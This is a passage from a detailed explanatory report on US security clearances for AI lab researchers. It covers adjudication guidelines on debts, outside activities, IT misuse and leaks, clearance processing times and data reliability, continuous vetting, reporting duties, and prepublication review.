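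| Mitigating condition | Does it apply? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Old, rare or unlikely to recur | Partly | She had one bad year, but judges treat an unpaid debt as recent |
| Beyond her control | Weakly | She couldn't sell, but she could have had more tax withheld or set money aside |
| Financial counseling | Yes | An accountant is helping her, and the debt is falling |
| Good-faith effort to repay | Yes | She started before the government asked |
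| Reasonable dispute | No | She agrees that she owes the money |
| Legal source of affluence | Yes, for the shares | Vesting records explain her wealth but don't excuse the unpaid tax |
| Arrangement with the tax authority | Yes | She has a plan and has never missed a payment |

She would probably be approved. The government alleged almost the same debt, about $181,000, against the cybersecurity manager, but he had no agreed plan, had owed tax since 2013 and made his large payments only after DCSA began asking questions. Matchinski's decision is the main reason for doubt, because about a year of payments was not enough in that case. But that applicant's tax debts covered eight years, and he had also fallen behind on his mortgage.

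If she had waited for the statement of reasons before calling the IRS, she would probably lose, even with the same debt and monthly payment. In the husband's case, Harvey quoted the Appeal Board's view that a payment arrangement doesn't compel a judge to approve someone, and that its timing matters. The board has also held that failing to have enough tax withheld is inherently within a person's control, so the company's refusal to let her sell would be a weak main argument.

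The IRS may also refuse a payment plan to someone with valuable shares. The National Law Review reports that in June 2026 the US Tax Court upheld the IRS's refusal of a plan to a taxpayer who owed more than $1.7 million and had earlier reported tens of millions of dollars in stock. The IRS had repeatedly asked him for updated financial information. The engineer should keep her own information current. If her company holds a tender offer, she should sell enough shares to pay off the whole debt, because an adjudicator could reasonably ask why she was still paying in installments when she could pay in full.

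### Guideline L: outside activities

Side work is a concern if it conflicts with a person's security duties or makes a leak more likely. Guideline L covers any job or service, paid or voluntary, for a foreign government, a foreign person or organization, or a representative of a foreign interest. It also covers work for anyone, American or foreign, who analyzes, discusses or publishes material on intelligence, defense, foreign affairs or protected technology. Failing to report an outside activity when required is also a concern.

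This could include much of what AI researchers do in their spare time. Unpaid advice to a London start-up meets the description, and a fellowship at a Washington think tank that writes about chip exports might too. Advising a Delaware start-up that has money from a foreign state's investment fund is harder to classify. The company is American, but if the adviser deals with the fund's director on the start-up's board, the government might see that director as representing a foreign interest. Shares in the start-up could also raise a question under Guideline B.

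Concerns about outside activities are simpler to resolve than most others. A security or counterintelligence office can review the activity and find no conflict, or the applicant can give it up once they learn of a conflict. Applicants should therefore list every advisory role, including unpaid ones, and be ready to resign from any the government objects to.

### Guideline M: use of information technology

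Guideline M covers entering, altering or using a computer system without authorization, and using one system to break into another. It also covers putting protected information on an unauthorized system, and adding, removing or copying software or media where the rules forbid it.

Authorization matters more than skill or intent. A security researcher who attacks a company's servers under its bug bounty program, which pays outsiders to find flaws, has permission as long as she stays within the program's terms. If she gets into a hospital's server uninvited, her access is unauthorized even if she only wants to report a flaw, though that motive and a prompt report would help.

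ODNI doesn't mention piracy by name. Installing cracked software on a work computer probably breaks the employer's rules and so falls under Guideline M. Downloading films at home fits that guideline less well, but copyright infringement can be a crime, so an adjudicator could raise it under Guideline J or as rule-breaking under Guideline E. Downloading a few films in college should be easy to mitigate. An engineer who knowingly downloaded a large library of pirated books to train a model has more to explain, and a manager's instruction would be only a partial excuse.

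The mitigating conditions cover conduct that is old or rare, minor misuse meant only to help the organization work better, honest mistakes that the person promptly corrected and reported, and misuse caused by poor training or unclear instructions.

### Guideline K and past leaks

Guideline K mainly covers mishandling classified material, but ODNI's definition of protected information includes proprietary information, so the guideline can apply to an employee who has never held a clearance. Conditions that can count against an applicant include deliberate or negligent disclosure to business contacts, the media or people at a conference, and storing protected material in an unauthorized place. A researcher who copied model weights to a personal drive could face allegations under both Guidelines K and M.

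Accidents are fairly easy to mitigate. If an engineer pasted confidential code into an outside chatbot, told the security team that afternoon and never did it again, she can argue that the disclosure was inadvertent, promptly reported and not part of a pattern. She would also need to show no evidence of compromise, which might require a letter from her employer.

A deliberate leak is much harder to mitigate. Suppose that three years ago a researcher gave a journalist internal documents about an unreleased model. The mitigating conditions for accidents and poor training wouldn't fit, so he would have to rely on the time that has passed and show that his attitude toward security has changed. Guideline E would apply too.

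His motive could help or hurt him. Leaking because he believed the company was hiding a danger is better than leaking for money or out of spite. But an adjudicator would ask whether he would do the same with a classified program he disapproved of, and a researcher who still says the leak was right may have no reassuring answer. His case would be stronger if he could say that he now knows the official channels for raising concerns and would use them. Someone who had reported the danger to a regulator under a whistleblower law would have a stronger case still, because that disclosure may not have been unauthorized.

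An applicant who leaked more than once as a senior employee three years ago would probably be refused. A junior researcher who leaked once ten years ago might well be forgiven if they have had a clean record since and fully disclosed the leak on the SF-86. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers called for tighter controls on what AI company staff can see after an alleged attempt to make secret recordings at OpenAI. Investigators may find more of these cases in future, because labs that adopt such controls will probably keep better records of who broke them.

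## How long does a clearance take, and why?

A contractor's employee now waits an average of 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance and 197 days for a first Secret one. Tom Giancoli of DCSA gave these figures to the government and industry committee on industrial security in September 2026, according to ClearanceJobs. At both levels, adjudication took longer than the investigation.

The government wants to be much faster. The table compares the September averages with the targets set by the Performance Accountability Council.

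| Stage | Top Secret, days | Target | Secret, days | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiation | 20 | 5 | 21 | 5 |
| Investigation | 97 | 45 | 59 | 15 |
| Adjudication | 126 | 15 | 117 | 10 |
| End to end | 243 | 75 | 197 | 40 |

The stage targets add up to ten days less than the end-to-end targets. All of them are goals for the finished vetting reform, which is now due at the end of fiscal 2028 (September 2028). Secret cases are furthest from their targets. They take almost five times as long as the end-to-end target, and their adjudication stage takes almost 12 times as long as its own target.

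At these averages, an engineer whose case opened on January 4, 2027 would get a decision on a Secret clearance around July 20, or on a Top Secret clearance in early September. Most people probably wait less than the average, because a few very slow cases raise it. A lab that sponsors five people on the same day should expect some to be ready months before others, even if none gets the temporary eligibility that lets some people start early.

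### Why the published figures disagree

The official figures in the table below range from 49 to 243 days, depending on whose cases they cover, how many of those cases they include and which stages they measure. The industry figures for late 2025 come from ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026). The government-wide and investigation-only figures come from the Performance Accountability Council and use the High and Moderate tiers, which also cover some jobs that don't involve classified work.

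| Period | Whose cases | What the figure covers | Cases included | Top Secret or High | Secret or Moderate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presented September 2026 | Industry | End to end | All | 243 | 197 |
| October to December 2025 | Industry | End to end | Fastest 90% | 227 | 156 |
| October to December 2025 | Whole government | End to end | Fastest 90% | 205 | 92 |
| January to March 2026 | Whole government | End to end | Fastest 90% | 148 | 85 |
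| April to June 2026 | All DCSA investigations | Investigation only | All | 82 | 57 |
| April to June 2026 | All DCSA investigations | Investigation only | Fastest 90% | 67 | 49 |

Congress established the "fastest 90 percent" measure in 2004. It leaves out the slowest tenth of cases, so it can be much lower than the average for everyone. If nine people wait 100 days and one waits 600, the fastest 90 percent average 100 days, but all ten average 150. The council began reporting on all cases with its figures for April to June 2026, and acknowledged that this would make the process look slower.

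The last two rows of the table show how long the slowest cases take. Top Secret investigations averaged 67 days for the fastest 90% of cases and 82 days for all cases, so the slowest tenth must have averaged about 217 days. The same calculation for Secret investigations gives about 129 days.

Industry cases also take longer than the government-wide average. In late 2025, when both sets of figures covered only the fastest 90 percent of cases, the difference was 64 days for Secret clearances and 22 days for Top Secret. Lab staff would be industry cases, so the industry figures are more useful for a lab's planning.

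It is harder to say whether industry's wait has grown since then. ClearanceJobs warns against comparing the 243 days with older figures, because the measure changed. If only the measure had changed, the slowest tenth of Top Secret cases would have averaged 387 days and the slowest tenth of Secret cases 566 days. Secret cases involve the simpler investigation, so it would be odd for them to have the longer delays, and part of the increase in the Secret figure is probably real.

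The investigation is only part of the wait for a clearance. In the spring the Performance Accountability Council announced the fastest investigations in more than a decade, at 57 days for Top Secret and 44 for Secret. Its next report gave longer times for the same quarter, 90 and 51 days. The earlier figures may cover only the end of the quarter, when cases were moving fastest.

Reported times can also start from different points. GAO found that ODNI counted from when the applicant submitted the form, which left out the 3 to 10 days people typically need to fill it in and another 2 to 5 if they have to correct it. ODNI planned to start counting this time in fiscal 2026. If DCSA's September figures include it, that may be why initiation takes 20 or 21 days, while the government-wide averages in summer 2025 were 12 days for High cases and 4 for Moderate.

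### What GAO's findings mean for these numbers

GAO tested 305 of ODNI's clearance statistics by recalculating each one from the relevant agency's case records. It found that 118 didn't match and 73 were incomplete, together 63 percent of the total. Of the 118 mismatches, 60 were off by at least half, but some were small, so the 63 percent figure doesn't mean that a published waiting time is probably far wrong.

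Figures on timeliness were among the worst. GAO found problems with 86 percent of them, compared with 77 percent of the figures on investigations and 42 percent of those on adjudications. The 36 timeliness errors ranged from 1 to 63 percent, and a single mistake by DCSA caused 30 of them.

To average the fastest 90 percent, DCSA should have removed the tenth of cases with the longest total times and used the rest to calculate the average for every stage. But it also removed the slowest tenth at each stage. A case that was investigated quickly but then waited five months for an adjudicator might have an ordinary total time. It would then belong in the figures, but DCSA would have left it out of the adjudication average.

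This made each stage look shorter than it was. The General Services Administration's average for initiation was calculated as 28 days instead of 36. ODNI also recorded that the Defense Department had met a timeliness goal for contractor staff when it had not.

DCSA made the mistake from fiscal 2020 and corrected its method starting with October 2024. Its stage figures for those years are therefore too low, and comparing them with later figures exaggerates how much the process has slowed.

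The September 2026 averages are safer because they include every case, so DCSA can't repeat the mistake. The averages for the three stages also add up exactly to the totals, as they should if they all come from the same cases. But GAO did not check whether the agencies' case records were correct, and in July 2026 it said ODNI had still not dealt with the reliability of its data. The averages are good enough for planning, but a difference of a few days from one quarter to the next may not reflect a real change in processing time.

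### How the queue shrank and then grew

An applicant's wait depends heavily on how many other cases are open. Justin Overbaugh, then DCSA's acting director, told Congress that the agency's inventory peaked at 725,000 cases in April 2018 (Overbaugh, 2026, *An Update on DOD's Struggling Background Check System*).

A standard result in queueing theory, known as Little's law, links the inventory to the wait:

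average wait in days = open cases ÷ cases finished per day

In fiscal 2025 DCSA carried out 426,400 Secret investigations, 142,800 Top Secret investigations and 423,300 suitability investigations, which check whether someone is fit for a federal job. The total is 992,500, or about 2,719 a day, not counting about 1.6 million quick criminal history checks and a few thousand investigations of specific issues. The table applies that daily rate to the council's inventory figures.

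| End of | Open cases | Average wait at the 2025 rate |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 244,000 | 90 days |
| March 2025 | 215,000 | 79 days |
| June 2025 | 203,000 | 75 days |
| September 2025 | 162,000 | 60 days |
| December 2025 | 109,000 | 40 days |
| March 2026 | 101,000 | 37 days |
| June 2026 | 121,000 | 45 days |

At the same rate, the 2018 peak would have meant a wait of about 267 days for the investigation alone.

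The 45-day estimate for June 2026 is lower than the published averages of 57 and 82 days, probably because it includes suitability cases, many of which need less work. The formula also assumes that cases arrive and leave at a steady rate. It gives an average for the whole queue and can't predict when DCSA will finish a particular case, because a simple case may be finished before a complicated one that arrived earlier.

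Between the end of March and the end of June 2026, the inventory grew by 20,000 cases. New cases exceeded finished ones by about 220 a day, or roughly 8 percent of DCSA's daily output. This small imbalance added about a week to the average wait. Published times count only completed cases, so the longer queue in June may not have fully affected the averages until the autumn.

Other official counts of the inventory are higher. Overbaugh gives just over 290,000 cases for September 2024, while the council's chart shows 259,000. The chart covers only initial investigations, and other cases have made up about 10 percent of the total, which accounts for nearly all the gap. For June 2026, the council's main report gives 121,000, but the supplement published by the Performance Accountability Council gives more than 152,000. The supplement also mentions 27,000 follow-ups to continuous vetting alerts,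 so the higher figure probably includes them.

### What makes the queue grow

**Demand** is the most obvious reason for the increase in 2026. Giancoli said requests for initial investigations had been high since February, including from industry. The council also points to a surge in requests from the military and from agencies filling urgent jobs, hiring seasonal staff or upgrading positions to a higher level of vetting. The council had expected the inventory to fall below 100,000 by the end of the fiscal year, but it rose. A lab can't control this demand, and its staff may wait longer because of military recruitment.

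**Alerts about people who already hold clearances** add to investigators' work, because they may have to follow up when an automated check turns up something like an arrest. The number of these follow-up cases tripled from 9,000 to 27,000 in the third quarter of fiscal 2026. They presumably compete with new applicants for investigators' time, so the reform can delay hiring, even for applicants with clean records, while finding problems among current holders sooner.

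Staffing limits how many cases DCSA can finish. The agency used overtime in 2025 to keep waiting times down, according to ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does it Take to Process a Security Clearance* (2025). Overtime is hard to sustain for years, so if much of the improvement depended on it, the queue could grow again when it ends. Overbaugh blamed management more than staff numbers, describing a talented workforce held back by burdensome processes that served to sustain layers of middle managers.

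**Rejected forms** delay the applicants affected but add little to the average wait. In the third quarter of fiscal 2026, DCSA and other investigating agencies rejected 2.9 percent of submissions for missing fingerprints, incomplete answers or a request for the wrong level of investigation, down from 3.4 percent the quarter before. Each took an average of 12.5 days to fix, which is less than half a day per applicant when spread over all applicants. The target rejection rate is 1 percent by fiscal 2028.

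Officials at the US Agency for International Development (USAID) told GAO that they found errors in half of the applications they reviewed, while DCSA officials put their figure at 5 percent. A lab new to the process could easily start closer to USAID's rate. Having a careful security officer is probably the cheapest way to save its staff two weeks.

**Shutdowns** had a less obvious effect. DCSA's inventory fell by 53,000 in the last three months of 2025, despite that autumn's 43-day shutdown. Investigators must have kept working, and agencies may also have sent them fewer new cases. The shutdown more clearly affected decisions, at least at the Energy Department. Slides attached to the NISPPAC minutes show that the department made 862 initial Top Secret decisions for its contractors in September, 739 in October, 679 in November and 1,323 in December. This looks like a delay followed by a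 rush to catch up.

### Why decisions now take longer than investigations

In the summer of 2025, investigation was still by far the longest stage. Across the government, High cases averaged 168 days in investigation and 40 in adjudication. DCSA then finished investigations faster than its adjudicators could decide the cases, which left many waiting for adjudication. Donna McLeod, a senior policy adviser at the agency, told the committee in March 2026 that reducing the inventory had sent a "massive influx" of cases to adjudication.

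DCSA's slides for the same meeting show the shift in industry's cases.

| Industry cases waiting for | End of fiscal 2025 | February 21, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Top Secret investigation | 12,300 | 4,900 |
| Top Secret adjudication | 1,600 | 3,000 |
| Secret investigation | 11,500 | 8,600 |
| Secret adjudication | 4,200 | 9,100 |
| Total | 29,600 | 25,600 |

The number of cases under investigation fell by 10,300, but the number awaiting a decision rose by 6,300, so the total fell by only 4,000. An engineer sponsored that winter may have had the investigation finish sooner than expected and then heard nothing for months. The inventory figures that the council and DCSA publicize count only investigations, so they omit the increase in cases awaiting a decision.

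McLeod expected adjudication times to improve considerably by the next quarter, as staff quickly closed new cases that raised no concerns. Six months later the averages were 126 and 117 days. The plan may have failed, or staff may have been closing many old cases. A case counts toward the average only when someone decides it, so closing old cases raises the average even as the queue shrinks. If that is the reason, the average should fall once the old cases are gone. A current count of the cases awaiting adjudication would show which explanation is right.

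### The late computer system

DCSA does this work on old software because its replacement is years late. *Personnel Vetting* (Czyz, 2026), testimony by the GAO director responsible for the subject, covers the history. In 2015, two cyberattacks on the Office of Personnel Management exposed vetting files on more than 22 million people. The Defense Department began building a new system, National Background Investigation Services (NBIS), in 2016.

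The department first expected to finish NBIS in 2019. It later promised the initial features by the end of fiscal 2023, missed that date too, and stopped development in early 2024 to rethink its approach. It is now modernizing the old systems instead of replacing them all. By the end of fiscal 2024 it had spent $2.4 billion on NBIS and the systems NBIS was meant to replace, and it expects to spend another $2.2 billion by 2031. Development should end in fiscal 2027, and DCSA plans to retire the main legacy investigation system by September 2027.

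GAO considers the new cost estimate reliable but not the schedule. The program has not identified its critical path, the chain of tasks in which any delay would delay the project, and it has not analyzed the risks to its dates. NBIS officials reply that they develop software in short cycles and that a critical path would misrepresent and constrain the work. Many software developers share that view, but the program's record supports GAO's assessment. By January 2026, at least 46 percent of the reform's NBIS-related milestones had slipped since April 2025.

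It isn't clear how much the delays to NBIS add to an applicant's wait. The reformers are counting on the system to decide simple cases automatically and leave adjudicators more time for difficult ones, so its lateness probably slows adjudication. The delays can't explain much of the investigation queue, because DCSA cut the queue by more than half without a finished system. Overbaugh considers the delays a symptom of deeper problems in the agency's culture, and told Congress that earlier assurances about the system's progress had been "too rosy".

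### What made investigations faster

The fastest 90 percent of Top Secret investigations took an average of 157 days in the last quarter of fiscal 2025 and 67 days three quarters later. Secret investigations went from 68 days to 49. Much of the drop came from working through old cases. The average stays high while investigators are finishing cases that have been open for a year, and it falls quickly once those cases are gone.

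DCSA had set up a "tiger team", a small group assigned to find ways to reduce the backlog. According to Executive Gov, the team studied the process, developed solutions, and adjusted them as it put them into practice. The agency hoped to get below 200,000 cases by the end of fiscal 2025 and ended the year with 162,000. DCSA also used overtime in the same period, and no published figures separate its effect from that of the team's work.

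Ending routine reinvestigations could have done little to shorten the queue. Agencies requested 7,716 of them in the second quarter of fiscal 2025 and 73 in the third quarter of fiscal 2026, but DCSA completes 7,716 cases in less than three days.

Automation has had more effect on adjudication. The eVetting service uses software to apply fixed rules to finished investigations and approve cases with no issues or only low-risk issues. The council counted more than 102,000 favorable decisions made this way across 34 agencies in 2025, and estimated that the method saved 4.2 million days in total, which is about 41 days per case. By June 2026, 39 of the 68 intended agencies were using the service.

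The software can approve Secret-level cases, so an engineer with a clean record might get a faster decision if the agency deciding the case uses it. It won't approve someone with a large tax debt or parents in Chengdu, but adjudicators could get to those cases sooner if they spend less time on simple ones.

DCSA is also trying artificial intelligence. In June 2026 an official said the agency wanted AI to make "these little tiny decisions" and then pass the results to a person (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). The "months to hours" claim can apply only to parts of the process, since the average Top Secret investigation for industry still took 97 days that September. AI could plausibly save a lot of time comparing forms with records or summarizing long files, but it can't do much about delays in reaching people, such as a former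 landlord who won't return an investigator's call.

DCSA could also conduct more interviews by video, which Overbaugh listed among the improvements it had yet to make. This could help labs in San Francisco if few investigators are nearby.

None of these figures show whether faster investigations are as thorough as slower ones. Average times could fall because investigators waste less time or because they ask fewer questions. A second team could check by repeating a sample of recent investigations and counting what the first team missed.

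### Delays outside the averages

People who need access for intelligence work may wait longer after a Top Secret decision, because they still need SCI approval and a briefing. At the March 2026 meeting, industry representatives complained that the nomination process was inefficient. They also said the military departments had not given companies more authority to brief their own staff, and that the issue had been unresolved for more than a year.

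An Air Force pilot program suggests that much of this delay is avoidable. Jeff Spinnanger of the Department of War told the meeting that the program had cut processing times by 60 to 80 percent and recovered about $100 million a year in billable contractor work. He didn't give the times in days, so a lab can't use his figures to plan a schedule. But such a large reduction from a change in procedure implies that people had mostly been waiting for paperwork. Spinnanger promised to argue for the same approach in the other services.

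Polygraphs can add time, and the published averages don't list them as a separate stage. Repeat tests can be weeks apart, and in the marijuana case before Judge Hogan the gap was ten weeks. A lab working for the National Security Agency should ask the agency at the start whether its staff will need polygraphs.

A secure facility may take longer to approve than the people who will work in it. Industry members told the committee that accreditation takes 12 to 18 months, partly because of a backlog at one accrediting organization. If a lab starts both processes at once, its cryptographers could be cleared before its own facility is accredited, and it would need to borrow space from the government or another contractor.

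Delays also affect people who already have clearances. LaToya Coleman, who represents industry on the committee, said unresolved vetting alerts had delayed employees' moves to new positions and programs (Jamison, 2026, *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting*). The averages for initial clearances don't include these delays.

Applicants with something to explain usually wait the longest. Investigators may need more records or another interview, and some cases lead to a statement of reasons. Lawyers at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals review 95 percent of these statements within 45 days, so most of the delay probably comes before that review. Hogan's applicant waited 25 months for his statement, about three times the current average for a Top Secret decision.

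## What happens after a clearance is granted?

A researcher who gets a clearance stays under review for as long as the eligibility lasts. Automated checks look for new arrests, debts and other problems, and the researcher has to report foreign trips, close foreign contacts and some changes in their finances. They may also have to show drafts to the government before publishing them. Until recently the government relied mainly on a new investigation every few years, but DCSA stopped accepting most requests for these reinvestigations at the end of June 2026.

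### What Trusted Workforce 2.0 replaced

ClearanceJobs describes the old model as a check every five or ten years, depending on the clearance level and the size of the backlog. Jones's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS* cites a 2017 job aid that lists intervals of six years for Top Secret and ten for Secret, both extended because of backlogs. An engineer with a Secret clearance who was arrested a year after approval could therefore go nine years before the next investigation, unless someone reported the arrest.

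Trusted Workforce 2.0, the reform that began in 2018, changes both how and how often the government investigates people. It merges five tiers of investigation into three. The Moderate and High tiers cover all clearances, as well as public trust jobs at the same risk levels, according to GAO. The Low tier covers low-risk jobs and access to buildings and computer systems.

The old investigation tiers separated clearances from public trust jobs. Under the new tiers, someone who moves from a moderate-risk public trust job to one that needs a Secret clearance should have to repeat less of the investigation. In April 2026, the FBI became the first agency approved to investigate under the new standards, and the others have until September 2027, according to the Performance Accountability Council. A lab employee whose case opens this winter may still be investigated under the old standards.

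In May, DCSA (2026) announced that contractors' cleared staff would no longer need periodic reinvestigations. Instead, everyone must submit an updated questionnaire every five years, whatever their clearance level. According to Executive Gov, DCSA wants current information for the automated checks and wants investigators to spend less time tracking down people who have moved. Deliberately leaving something off the five-year form is as risky as leaving it off the first one.

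A few reinvestigations continue. DCSA is finishing those that agencies had already ordered. Until new procedures are ready, agencies also use reinvestigations to resolve serious problems. The Energy Department now starts one only when it can't resolve an alert or something an employee has reported. Its Top Secret reinvestigation decisions for contractors fell from 307 in the first three months of 2025 to 44 in the last three, according to NISPPAC slides.

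President Clinton's 1995 order on clearances still requires periodic reinvestigation. Jones explains that ODNI and the Office of Personnel Management got around this requirement in February 2020 by deciding that enrollment in an approved continuous vetting program counts as compliance. A future Director of National Intelligence could presumably bring reinvestigations back without congressional approval.

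### How continuous vetting works

Agencies enroll their cleared staff in one of two systems, DCSA's Mirador or ODNI's Continuous Evaluation System. The software checks each person against criminal, terrorism and financial databases and public records. Official descriptions of these checks are fairly general, and Jones found that secondhand lists of the exact categories contradict each other, so a researcher can't know precisely what the software will detect.

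The checks will also draw on more sources as the government moves through three planned stages, numbered 1.25, 1.5 and 2.0. People in national security positions are at 1.5. The Performance Accountability Council expects to move them to 2.0 in fiscal 2028, if DCSA's delayed computer system is ready.

If police arrest a cleared engineer for drunk driving, the arrest matches her record in Mirador and produces an alert. DCSA staff check that the alert is about the right person, whether the government already knew, and whether the matter is serious enough to pursue. If it isn't, they close the alert. Otherwise they may ask her for an explanation and court papers, or send the case to an investigator. An adjudicator then applies the same 13 guidelines used for new applicants.

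She would probably keep her clearance if this was her first offense and she had reported it. In a more serious case, the government can suspend her access while it decides. If it proposes to revoke her eligibility, she gets a statement of reasons and the same hearing rights as a contractor's employee applying for the first time. In its strategic plan, DCSA (2026) promises that people "will own every trust decision", so software should not be able to revoke a clearance by itself.

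Many arrests will reach DCSA through Rap Back, an FBI service that keeps a person's fingerprints and compares them with new ones that police send in. Without it, an agency learns of an arrest only when it next searches the records or someone reports it. DCSA (2026) is enrolling industry in three phases:

1. People whose fingerprints DCSA has held since May 2018 or later, starting in April 2026.
2. People whose fingerprints the FBI has held since June 2010 or later.
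3. Everyone else, at a date not yet set. Their employers may have to pay for fingerprinting.

New lab applicants give fingerprints at the start, so they shouldn't add to the cost of the third phase. Their security officer must give them the FBI's notice about Rap Back, but they don't have to sign it. Rap Back can report only arrests in which police took fingerprints and sent them to the FBI, so it won't reveal an unpaid tax bill and will probably miss an arrest in Thailand.

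### Enrollment and alerts

By June 2026, continuous vetting covered 78 percent of the people the government vets, up from 72 percent the previous September. Cleared staff were already enrolled, so most of those not yet enrolled hold public trust or low-risk jobs. But the Performance Accountability Council rates this part of the reform "Poor" because improvements to continuous vetting are late.

In trade reports of a September 2026 meeting, ClearanceJobs puts the number of industry employees enrolled at 984,000 and Jamison puts it at 948,000. Both say this is about a quarter of the total. Someone probably swapped two digits, but the official quarterly reports don't count industry separately, so only the meeting's minutes could settle which figure is right. The difference is less than 4 percent and doesn't affect a lab's planning.

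Continuous vetting produces about 1.13 new actionable alerts a quarter for every hundred people enrolled, according to the Performance Accountability Council. "Actionable" here means that the government didn't already have the information. At that rate, a lab with 500 cleared employees should expect about 23 alerts a year.

The alert rate can change a lot. Czyz told Congress that alerts needing review rose from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal 2023 to more than 100,000 in the third quarter of fiscal 2025. Jones measured the bars on an official chart and estimated a peak of about 125,000 the next quarter, followed by a fall to about 50,000, which the council hasn't explained. The figure of 1.13 alerts per hundred people comes from the quarter after the peak. The same arithmetic gives almost 3 per hundred at the peak, so the lab with 500 cleared employees might have had 14 alerts in three months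 instead of six.

Little is known about how long alerts take to resolve. The Department of Homeland Security's slides for the March meeting show average resolution times from 15 to 71 days across its component agencies, with 93 percent of alerts classified as low risk. In September the department reported an average of 13 days for more than 500,000 alerts in a quarter, according to Jamison. That count is hard to believe, because the March slides show about 15,000 alerts and about 337,000 people enrolled. The department may have counted every automated match, including those that staff dismissed at once, which would also lower the average.

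These numbers may be unreliable. GAO checked agencies' continuous vetting statistics for one quarter of 2024 and found 86 percent of them inaccurate or incomplete.

### The employers' complaint

Employers complain that an open alert can stop a cleared employee from moving to another contract or a special access program, even while the employee still works in a trusted position. At the September meeting, LaToya Coleman asked DCSA to say how long it should take to resolve an alert and to involve the company's security officer earlier.

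DCSA's Tom Giancoli replied that the agency was collecting more information on how it manages and resolves alerts, and that it had trouble contacting some of the people concerned. ClearanceJobs reports that some of them have changed employers or left trusted work. DCSA officials said they would consider the suggestion about security officers but gave no deadline for resolving alerts.

Involving the security officer sooner seems sensible, since the officer usually knows where an employee is and whether a project is waiting for them. But the employer might then learn about a debt or an arrest that turns out to be someone else's. DCSA could reduce that risk by first checking that the alert is about the right person and then telling the officer only that it needs to reach the employee.

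DCSA's new online portal may have the opposite effect, because it is meant to let employees report events directly to the agency. At the NISPPAC meeting in March, Douglas Cameron asked how companies could meet their own duty to report adverse information if their security officers never saw it. The minutes list his question as unanswered.

### What a cleared researcher must report

Clearance holders under continuous vetting still have a duty to report. ODNI's Security Executive Agent Directive 3 (SEAD 3), in force since June 2017, sets out what people with access to classified information must tell their security office.

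| Event | Who must report it |
|---|---|
| Personal foreign travel | Everyone, before leaving |
| Contact with a known or suspected foreign intelligence service | Everyone |
| A continuing relationship with a foreign national that involves affection, obligation or intimacy | Everyone |
| Applying for foreign citizenship, or having a foreign passport | Everyone |
| An arrest, a bankruptcy, or a debt more than 120 days overdue | Everyone |
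| Treatment for drug or alcohol problems | Everyone |
| An attempt to extract secrets, or a journalist's request for them | Everyone |
| A foreign bank account, property or direct role in a foreign business | Top Secret and Q |
| An unusual gain of $10,000 or more | Top Secret and Q |
| Marriage, a new live-in partner, or a foreign roommate for more than 30 days | Top Secret and Q |

Clearance holders must also report some worrying behavior by cleared colleagues, including drug misuse, unexplained wealth and refusal to follow security rules. Some lab staff may find this the most uncomfortable duty, since it could mean reporting a friend for using cannabis.

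A researcher who travels has to file paperwork regularly, but it isn't especially hard. Suppose she has Top Secret eligibility and flies to Vienna for a machine-learning conference. The trip isn't for the government, so she should treat it as personal travel and send her itinerary to the security officer before she goes. An agency can refuse a trip it considers too dangerous. She doesn't have to report everyone who stops at her poster, because SEAD 3 exempts limited or casual public contact.

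It is harder to say whether she must report her Austrian co-author. If they only exchange drafts, the contact is professional, and she may not have to report it. If she spends the following week at his family's house, they are plainly friends and she should. After the first report, she needs to update it only if the relationship changes significantly. When in doubt she should report, because a friendship looks worse if the government finds it before she reports it.

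Reporting an event promptly also helps if it later triggers an alert. Jones points out that an alert is viewed differently if the person had already disclosed the event. The government separately counts alerts about matters it already knew of.

### Review before publication

The rules on publishing depend on which agreements a researcher has signed. Everyone with access to classified information signs the standard nondisclosure agreement, which bans them for life from disclosing it. If they are unsure whether something is classified, they must ask before disclosing it, but this agreement doesn't require them to submit every paper they write.

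People with SCI access sign a second, stricter agreement, under which they must submit for government review anything they plan to publish that contains SCI, describes activities that produce it or relate to it, or might derive from it. The requirement covers talks, blog posts and fiction as well as papers, and it continues after they leave. The government has 30 working days to respond. Some agencies, including the CIA and the National Security Agency, have broader rules.

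Separately, under the federal rule for cleared contractors, a lab can't release any information about a classified contract, even if it's unclassified, without the approval that the contract specifies. So a researcher whose draft has been cleared may still have to wait for the lab to get permission.

The courts have upheld prepublication review. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court made a former CIA officer hand over the profits from a book he had published without review, although the government didn't claim the book contained classified information. In *Edgar v. Haines* (2021), a federal appeals court rejected a challenge by five former officials who argued that the system was too vague and gave reviewers too much discretion.

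Thirty working days is about six weeks, a long time in AI research. A researcher doing classified cryptanalysis could probably publish a paper on making chips run faster without submitting it for review. If she wrote about using language models to find weaknesses in ciphers, she should submit the draft well before the conference deadline, though a rival could still publish the same result while she waits.

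If an uncleared colleague independently finds an attack that she knows from classified work, she also can't confirm it, correct it or explain why it matters. She can't discuss it freely after a leak either, because an unauthorized disclosure doesn't declassify information. A lab would do well to give its classified cryptography work to people who don't publish in the field, if it has enough of them.

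### Does continuous vetting speed up first clearances?

Continuous vetting doesn't shorten any step for a new applicant, who still needs a full investigation and an adjudicator's decision. It could help only indirectly, by leaving investigators and adjudicators more time for new cases.

People who are already cleared benefit more directly, because they avoid a full reinvestigation and the government can deal with their problems before they grow. DCSA estimates that it now learns of bad behavior three years earlier for high-risk positions and seven years earlier for moderate-risk ones. The three-year figure is plausible, since if problems arise evenly over a six-year cycle, the next investigation comes three years later on average. But the same reasoning gives five years for a ten-year cycle, not seven. DCSA may have allowed for late reinvestigations, or its seven-year estimate may be too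 high.

Continuous vetting must also take much less work than the old schedule. Reinvestigating every cleared person every five or ten years would mean 10 to 20 reinvestigations a year per hundred people. At the recent rate, a hundred people produce between four and five new alerts a year, and many of those don't need an investigator. At the 2025 peak, they would have produced between 11 and 12 a year, so continuous vetting saved less work then.

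Most of this saving came years ago, and it didn't make first clearances faster. The Performance Accountability Council's chart of reinvestigations completed since 2020 has a scale that reaches 120,000 a quarter. Jones estimates that only about 5,200 were left by the end of 2025. Czyz reports that first Top Secret clearances took longer and longer from fiscal 2022 to 2025. They might have taken even longer without the reform, but other problems clearly added more time than it saved.

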